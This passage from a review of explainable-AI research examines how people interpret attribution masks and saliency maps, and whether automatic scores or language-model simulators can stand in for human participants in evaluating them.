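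With random values, the colour of a neighbouring word affected how important a word seemed to people. When the two words formed a phrase, such as "New York", a stronger colour on "New" made people rate "York" as more important, provided that "York" itself was moderately highlighted. Psychologists call this assimilation. When the two words did not form a phrase, a stronger colour on the neighbour made the word seem less important, which psychologists call contrast.

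The evidence for the details is weak. For random values, the three significant neighbour effects had p-values of 0.002, 0.038 and 0.049. With SHAP values, both assimilation and contrast came from the right-hand neighbour within a phrase, whereas with random values that neighbour had no significant effect. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that the results differ because SHAP values for nearby words depend on each other.

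Assimilation may also be a reasonable inference. If a model relies on "New York" but the attribution method assigns most of the importance to "New", a reader who treats "York" as more important than the mask shows has corrected the mask. The researchers question whether masks should score single words at all, but they did not test an alternative.

### Noticing parts and missing conditions

Masks also affect which explanations people think of. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked participants to name two or three features that a cat and horse detector was sensitive to, before predicting its output for each photograph. They sorted the answers into features a map could mark on or near the animal, such as ears, legs, fur, outline or a saddle, and general attributes, such as background, colour, lighting, contrast and blur.

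Features that a map could mark made up 83.9% of the answers from people who saw maps, compared with 54.6% from people who did not. For horses, people with maps more often mentioned the legs, tail, belly and outline, and less often the background and colour. Showing the network's scores made no significant difference.

This is good evidence that people notice what maps mark, but weaker evidence that maps make them overlook other things. The measure is a share of the features people name, so it can rise without anyone overlooking anything. Someone who names one body part and the lighting has a share of 50%, and naming two more body parts raises it to 75%. Alqaraawi and colleagues say it is unclear whether maps draw attention away from general attributes. Their second group of features also includes trees and other background objects, which a map could mark.

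Still, a map could hide a cause that has no location in the image, such as brightness. Suppose a network detects horses in bright photographs and misses them in dim ones. The maps for detected horses mark the legs and outline, so a viewer concludes that the network looks for legs. The viewer then wrongly predicts a detection in a dim photograph where the legs are clearly visible. The map for a missed horse is little help because such maps, as the researchers observed, usually highlight very little, and so don't show what was lacking.

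Even a viewer who knows that legs matter cannot tell from the map how far the score would fall without them. Alqaraawi and colleagues recommend adding measures that cover many images, such as how the output varies with brightness or how sensitive it is to a particular feature.

### Reading in more than is there

People may also read an explanation correctly and then draw conclusions it doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants saw four explanations of a model that predicted the risk of a chronic disease. For each explanation, they marked two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of the two.

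The four explanations were a bar chart of how important each feature was to the model overall, a plot of how the prediction changed with two features, a counterfactual (a change to the patient's values that would flip the prediction), and the model's own equation or decision tree. None was an attribution mask, though the bar chart was the closest. In the table, figures marked "about" are calculated from the paper's regression.

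| Explanation | Correct on what it settled | Correct on what it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Plot of two features | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

People most often read too much into the two explanations that they understood best. On average, participants chose "cannot infer" for roughly 28% of the statements that could not be judged from the explanation and 19% of those that could, so they barely distinguished between the two. People who wrongly thought that they could judge a statement from the feature importance chart were significantly more confident than those who recognised that they could not.

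The evidence linking ease to misreading comes from only four explanations. In the regression, only the counterfactual differed significantly from the model itself on the open statements. Each explanation was also tested with its own statements, some of which may have been more tempting than others. For the bar chart, one open statement was that a higher body mass index and more insulin would raise the predicted risk of diabetes. Many people would call that true from general knowledge, whatever the chart showed.

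The same mistake is easy to make with a mask. Like the bar chart, many heatmaps show how much a region mattered but not whether it counted for or against the output, so a viewer may assume that a bright region counted in favour. Masks also describe one output at a time, but according to Xuan and colleagues, Chromik and colleagues found that people shown feature attributions for individual outputs drew conclusions about the model as a whole.

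### Ratings and performance

Participants' ratings of explanations in Hase and Bansal's study did not reliably show whether the explanations helped them predict the system's outputs, so asking people how well they understood a mask may not reveal that they misread it. Participants rated whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". On income records, they gave the composite display 5.10 out of 7, the second-highest rating, but its estimated effect on simulation accuracy was close to zero. On film reviews, they rated LIME highest, and its estimated effect was also close to zero. For individual answers about income records, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of between −2.6 and +5.3 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction, and the result for film reviews was similar.

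After the test, Baer and colleagues asked participants to rate five statements about the highlights, such as whether they understood how the AI worked. Among people who had seen fully correct highlights, the ratings correlated with simulation accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43. With less accurate highlights, most correlations were close to zero. Even in the group with correct highlights, the ratings tracked accuracy mainly among people who correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 outputs, and were almost unrelated to accuracy among the rest.

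Part of this pattern arises because scores at 70% and 55% overlap varied little more than they would from guessing, which left hardly any differences in skill that could correlate with the ratings. The group with 85% overlap is more informative because some of its members learned to predict, but most of its correlations were also near zero. With about 50 people per group, though, a correlation can easily be off by 0.2 or more.

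People also overrated their own understanding. At 55% overlap, where average accuracy was barely above chance, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those who saw correct highlights. Feedback can reduce this overconfidence. Participants in HIVE rated their own understanding lower after seeing their scores.

Average ratings fell as Baer and colleagues' highlights became less accurate, so averages can reflect the accuracy of highlights even when individual ratings are not very informative. But averages are not reliable for comparing displays, because Bansal and colleagues' hand-picked phrases and Pafla and colleagues' human highlights both got better ratings without making people more accurate.

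Researchers still use ratings as evidence for new masks. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), participants rated the maps from classifiers trained in a new way as more sufficient and trustworthy.

### What people have to know already

A mask describes the model, so a person who wants to know whether an output is right has to supply some knowledge of the task. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, turned this into a formal argument. Let $f$ be the rule that gives the true label, $g$ the model, and $z$ an indicator of the model's mistakes:

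$$z(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(x) \neq g(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An attribution method computes its explanation from $g$ alone. The explanation can help people predict an output they cannot see, even if they know nothing about the task. Once they can see the output, they need some intuition about the task to learn anything more about $f$ or $z$ from the explanation.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who knows no human language and watches a model sort texts by topic. The alien can learn from highlights on "basketball" that the model connects this string of symbols with sport. But the alien cannot tell whether the connection makes sense, so it cannot use the highlights to judge whether the label is right.

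The argument depends on the assumption that the output is already the model's best possible answer, so that the explanation holds no unused information about mistakes. This excludes cases like Jacovi and Goldberg's invented system, where even an alien given feedback could learn that highlighted punctuation means a mistake. The argument also leaves out confidence scores, which people can use without understanding the task. A mask that looks fainter when the model's confidence is low could carry some of the same information.

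The paper's experiment tested how people's intuitions affect whether they agree with a model. In it, 242 people used someone's age and education to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from a simulated model that highlighted one of the two facts. People agreed with the model 70.6% of the time when the facts were labeled only "feature A" and "feature B", compared with 54.3% when they knew what the facts were.

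Of the people who saw the real names, 70 believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. Every profile described someone who was either young and well educated or older and poorly educated, so these 70 would expect the younger group to earn more. The table shows how often they agreed with the model.

| Model's prediction | Education highlighted | Age highlighted |
|---|---|---|
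| Income follows education | 90.7% | 83.6% |
| Income goes against education | 22.1% | 25.0% |

The top row isolates the effect of the highlight, because the predictions were the same and only the marked fact differed. People agreed more often when the model seemed to have used the fact they would have used themselves (p = 0.017). The difference was 10 of 140 answers. Agreement depended far more on whether the prediction matched their expectations, and highlights did little to increase it when the prediction did not. The profiles were invented and had no true incomes, so the experiment cannot show whether the extra agreement was justified.

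### Why a plausible mask is weak evidence

The intuition that lets someone reject "wolf" because of highlighted snow also lets a sensible-looking mask reassure them. How much reassurance is justified depends on how often masks look sensible when the model is wrong. Suppose the model is right on a share $a$ of inputs, and its mask looks plausible with probability $p$ when it is right and $q$ when it is wrong. Then

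$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{plausible mask}) = \frac{a\,p}{a\,p + (1-a)\,q}$$

Suppose a model is right 75% of the time ($a = 0.75$), and its mask looks plausible for 90% of its correct outputs ($p = 0.9$) and 80% of its wrong ones ($q = 0.8$). A plausible mask should then raise a person's confidence in an output only from 75% to 77%. An implausible mask should lower it to 60%, so the output is still more likely right than wrong. Masks help people judge whether an output is right only if $p$ and $q$ are far apart. They are close when a classifier that confuses two breeds of terrier highlights the dog's face whether or not it names the right breed.

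Intuition can also lead people to dismiss a correct mask. In one collection of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" is a sign that a review is fake. All the hotels are in Chicago, and people who invent a stay tend to name the city instead of giving details such as the street or neighbourhood. Few readers would guess this, so highlighting "Chicago" looks like an error. Chen and colleagues suggest adding the model's record to the explanation, for example that it is right 90% of the time when "Chicago" is an important word. Even someone with no intuitions about the task could use that information, but they did not test this in their experiment.

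## Whether automatic scores and simulated users can replace participants

A computer can score hundreds of versions of an attribution method overnight, while an experiment with people takes weeks to prepare and gives slightly different results with each new sample. Researchers who develop attribution methods therefore mostly test them with automatic scores or simulated users instead of participants. These substitutes are useful only if methods that do well on them also help people.

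Studies with participants can be inexpensive, so saving money is a fairly weak reason to use automatic scores or simulated users instead. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method in one scenario at $50, and Kim and colleagues spent $70 on a HIVE study of Grad-CAM with 50 people. At Colin and colleagues' rate of $1.40 per person, the 148 people per group needed to detect a 5-point difference would cost about $210 per group before fees. Kim and colleagues say the real obstacles are usually the time and expertise needed to design a study and build its interface. Poché and colleagues' simulated users took 590 hours on H100 processors, which at $2 an hour would cost about $1,200, the same as Colin and colleagues' 24 groups at $50 each.

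### Deletion and localisation

A *deletion* score tests whether a mask marks what the classifier used. Software removes the pixels that the mask ranks highest, a batch at a time, and records the classifier's score for the class after each step. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ of $K$ steps, the deletion score is roughly the average

$$D = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K} S_c\big(x^{(k)}\big)$$

Suppose the "wolf" score for the husky in the snow starts at 0.9. Removing pixels in one mask's order lowers the score to 0.3, 0.2 and then 0.1, so $D$ is 0.375. With another mask, the score falls to 0.8, 0.6 and then 0.1, so $D$ is 0.6. A lower $D$ is better because it means the top-ranked pixels mattered most. An *insertion* score works in reverse, restoring the top-ranked pixels first.

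One variant, ROAR, retrains the classifier after each removal, so that the score doesn't fall just because the altered images look strange. The software also has to replace the removed pixels with something, such as black, and this choice favours attribution methods that use the same replacement. For example, a deletion score that blacks out pixels measures nearly the same thing as Occlusion, which blacks out patches.

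*Localisation* scores compare the mask with a box that a person has drawn around the object. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its brightest point lies inside the box. Intersection over union (IoU) measures the overlap:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{area in both the mask and the box}}{\text{area in either}}$$

If the box covers 40% of the image, the mask covers 30% and the two overlap on 20%, the IoU is 20/50, or 0.4. A common test requires an IoU above 0.5, so this mask would fail it but could still score a hit in the pointing game.

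These scores assume that the classifier relies on the object. The husky classifier relies on the snow, so a mask that correctly highlights the snow barely overlaps with a box around the dog and scores close to zero, while a misleading mask that marked the dog would score well.

### How the scores relate to people's results

Colin and colleagues plotted deletion scores against Utility, their measure of how much a method improves people's predictions, for six methods in three scenarios. They found at most a weak relationship, and it may have been negative. In the husky and leaf scenarios, the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores. Insertion and a third faithfulness score predicted Utility no better.

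Few of the plot's 18 points are informative. No method helped on the foxes, so the differences between methods there may well be chance. On the leaves, people's accuracy varied by only 5.4 percentage points across the six methods, about half the difference that groups of 30 can reliably detect. Only the six results on huskies remain, and with six points a correlation has to be stronger than 0.81 to be significant, so a fairly good score could easily have looked useless.

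Colin and colleagues also suggest that focusing too heavily on faithfulness seems to make methods less useful, but this evidence isn't enough to show that. When Baer and colleagues moved highlights away from the region they knew to be decisive, people's predictions became much worse. Faithfulness can clearly matter, so deletion may be a poor measure of it.

One automatic score, the visual similarity between the two classes' highlighted patches, did track Utility. Colin and colleagues used it to explain why masks failed on the foxes. In their published figures, its correlation with Utility is −0.75 across all 18 points, and −0.97 for huskies, −0.62 for leaves and −0.31 for foxes. But most of the overall correlation comes from differences between the three scenarios, and the researchers turned to this score after two others had failed to explain their results. It has not been shown to predict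 how useful masks will be for a new classifier.

Nguyen and colleagues instead tested whether people do better on images where the heatmap fits the object well. For 150 correctly labelled ImageNet photographs with Grad-CAM maps, the correlation between people's accuracy and the map's score was 0.22 for IoU, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for the localisation test. For Grad-CAM on dogs, and for Extremal Perturbation on both sets, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

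These correlations are probably too low, because each group gave only about two answers per image, which makes people's accuracy on each image very uncertain. If the images' true acceptance rates averaged 87% with a standard deviation of 15 points, an observed correlation of 0.22 would correspond to a true one of about 0.38. Even a true correlation need not mean that the heatmap helped, since a photograph of one large, clear object is easy both to label and to localise. Every label in this analysis was right, so it cannot test whether better localisation helps people catch mistakes.

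Kim and colleagues found a near-zero correlation between the localisation scores of Grad-CAM maps and people's confidence in the model's predictions. The scores also had no meaningful relationship with which of four explanations people chose.

A developer still can't tell from this evidence whether the method with the better score will help people more. Researchers would need to compare many methods to find out, but Nguyen and colleagues' analysis covered two and Kim and colleagues' covered only one. A study would need about 29 methods to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 between methods' scores and their effects on people, even if researchers could measure those effects exactly.

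Localisation may be a better substitute for participants on the tasks where Müller found that maps help, which are those where people need to know where to look. If a radiologist is searching for a fracture and the box marks it, IoU measures something the radiologist needs. IoU is not useful in this way when a dog fills the photograph, because people can already see where the dog is.

### A score that predicts ratings

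Another approach is to use people's opinions to train a score that predicts which explanations they prefer. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024) introduced *PASTA*, which includes such a score and a benchmark covering 20 explanation techniques on four collections of images.

A score that predicts how people rate masks could replace a survey of those ratings, but not a task in which participants predict or correct a model's outputs. Even a perfect predictor of ratings would have favoured Bansal and colleagues' hand-picked phrases over LIME's, although the hand-picked phrases did not improve people's decisions. Developers who optimised for such a score could end up with masks that look sensible whether or not the model is right, which would be little use for catching mistakes.

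### Training a student

Simulated users do attempt a task. Pruthi and colleagues, in *Evaluating Explanations*, treated the model under study as a teacher and trained a second model, the student, to imitate its outputs. One student learns from the outputs alone and another also learns from explanations. Neither sees explanations at test time, so leakage cannot help. The value of the explanations is the difference in simulation accuracy:

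$$\text{value} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{student with explanations}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{student without}}$$

This is much like Colin and colleagues' design, in which people study highlights and then predict without them. But a student model may need thousands of examples, and it can pick up patterns in attribution scores that no person would notice.

A quicker option is to prompt a language model to make the predictions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* used both approaches on three models that answer questions about Wikipedia passages. For 1,204 pairs of questions, a language-model judge saw a model's answer to the first question and predicted its answer to the second, with or without an explanation of the first answer. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exact predictions for one of the models, Llama-3, with two judges. The last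 column shows how often the two judges gave the same prediction.

| Explanation | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Judges agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +3.9 | 28.6% |
| Sentence and its top token | +8.9 | +3.9 | 35.9% |
| Single token | −0.3 | −0.1 | 31.9% |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | +1.7 | +0.6 | 14.2% |
| Model's justification after answering | +3.2 | +1.6 | 35.2% |
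| Model's reasoning before answering | +24.0 | +17.9 | 52.7% |

Quoting the most influential sentence was the best way to present an attribution, though the model's own reasoning helped more. Quoting a random sentence added only 4.5 points with GPT-5-mini, so it mattered which sentence was quoted.

However, the attribution may have given the judge information about the passage rather than about the model. The prompts printed in the paper's appendix contain the questions and the first answer but not the passage, so a quoted sentence would give the judge text that was not otherwise in its prompt. Both questions concern the same passage, so a sentence that answers the first is more likely than a random one to help with the second. This would also explain why rewording the attribution removed nearly all of its benefit. The reworded version still identified what the model had relied on, but it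 could leave out details needed for the second question.

Two other results fit this explanation. Llama-3's reasoning added 24.0 points when the judge was predicting Llama-3 and an average of 18.2 when it was predicting the other two models, so about three quarters of the gain had little to do with Llama-3 in particular. In the student version of the test, where the student did have the passage, only the models' step-by-step reasoning consistently helped. A person who sees highlights on a passage can normally read the rest of it, so the 16.9-point gain is weak evidence of what sentence highlights would do for people.

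The results also depended on the judge. With DeepSeek-R1, quoting the sentence alone was no better than quoting it with its top token, and the sentence-only format's lead over the other two attribution formats fell from more than 15 points to 3 or 4. When the judges were given the sentence, their predictions of whether Llama-3 would answer the second question or call it unanswerable matched each other only 40% of the time.

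### Simulators that do the task themselves

Poché and colleagues tested whether language models use the explanations at all. Their classifiers sorted film reviews by sentiment, news by topic, biographies by profession and short texts by emotion. In the full version of the test, a simulator read 20 texts and the classifier's outputs for them, with or without explanations, and then predicted the classifier's outputs for 20 new texts. The classifier was wrong on half of these 40 texts.

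In one condition, the simulators received only a task description and the class names, with no information about the classifier. They still predicted more than 70% of its outputs on several collections. Always giving the true label would have scored about 50%, so a simulator had to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes to reach 70%.

Balancing right and wrong outputs, as Hase and Bansal recommend, is therefore not enough for simulated users. It keeps someone who knows only the task at 50% accuracy in predicting the classifier's outputs if their mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. But two models may well make mistakes on the same texts, and some of these shared mistakes may be errors in the official labels.

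On one collection of film reviews, the simulators instead gave the true label more than 90% of the time when they had no examples to learn from. They matched the classifier on only 45 to 53% of these reviews, whatever they were shown, because they were judging the reviews, much as people do, rather than predicting the classifier's output. Telling one simulator to reproduce that output even when its own answer differed generally lowered its scores.

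Explanations made little difference to the simulators. Word attributions from LIME significantly helped one of the four and significantly hurt another. When the researchers compared ten attribution methods, LIME came first, but its average lead over each of the others was only 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. None of the 45 pairwise differences was significant, so a developer could not have used these simulators to choose between attribution methods. By comparison, Colin and colleagues' human participants predicted the husky classifier's outputs 17 points better with the best method than with the worst.

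To stop simulators from solving the task themselves, *ConSim* had replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0". Poché and colleagues showed that this lets an empty explanation score well. Theirs only named the class, for example by linking "Class_0" with "surgeon". It was no better than no explanation when the real class names were visible, but with the names hidden it scored 13.8 points more than no explanation and 2.2 points more than the best genuine explanation of the same type. The simulator could learn from it what the labels meant and then classify the texts itself. Highlighted words could leak the labels in the same way, since "dentistry" marked in a biography reveals which class is "dentist".

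The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. Larger models might imitate a classifier better, but they would also be better at the tasks themselves. Poché and colleagues recommend novel or difficult tasks, for much the same reason that experimenters have used invented aliens and artificial curves with people. Explanations helped most clearly with emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance.

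### People and language models on the same questions

Hong and Roth used both human participants and language-model judges to predict GPT-4's answers to edited yes/no questions. On the questions that people answered, the predictions of the weaker judge, GPT-3.5, matched theirs an average of 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. The paper's breakdown by type of edit implies that the stronger judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with people less often, on 56.6% of questions both with and without explanations.

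This agreement is hardly higher than unrelated predictions would produce. People predicted GPT-4's answers correctly 61 to 63% of the time. If a judge were right 80% of the time and its mistakes were unrelated to people's, the two would agree on about 57% of the questions.

On the questions where the judges guessed, explanations raised both judges' accuracy by 1 to 3 points on average, close to the gain for people. These averages are approximate, since they cover different questions in each round and a few published rows list more correct predictions than guesses. The judges' gains appear much larger when declining to guess counts as a wrong prediction. By that measure, GPT-4's explanations raised accuracy by about 30 points for GPT-3.5 and by 16 to 19 points for GPT-4.1, but by only 2 points for people. This comparison is unfair because the judges could decline to guess, while people had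 to choose an answer. GPT-3.5 guessed on about 53% of questions without explanations and 84% with them.

The explanations therefore mainly made the judges more willing to answer. The judges may have reproduced part of the human result here, since people's confidence also rose sharply with almost no gain in accuracy. But the judges did not match people on which questions the explanations helped with most. People gained most, 6 points, on questions with added context, where GPT-4.1 gained 1 to 2 points. With only 100 human answers for each type of edit, people's ranking of the edits is too uncertain to show that GPT-4.1's ranking was wrong.
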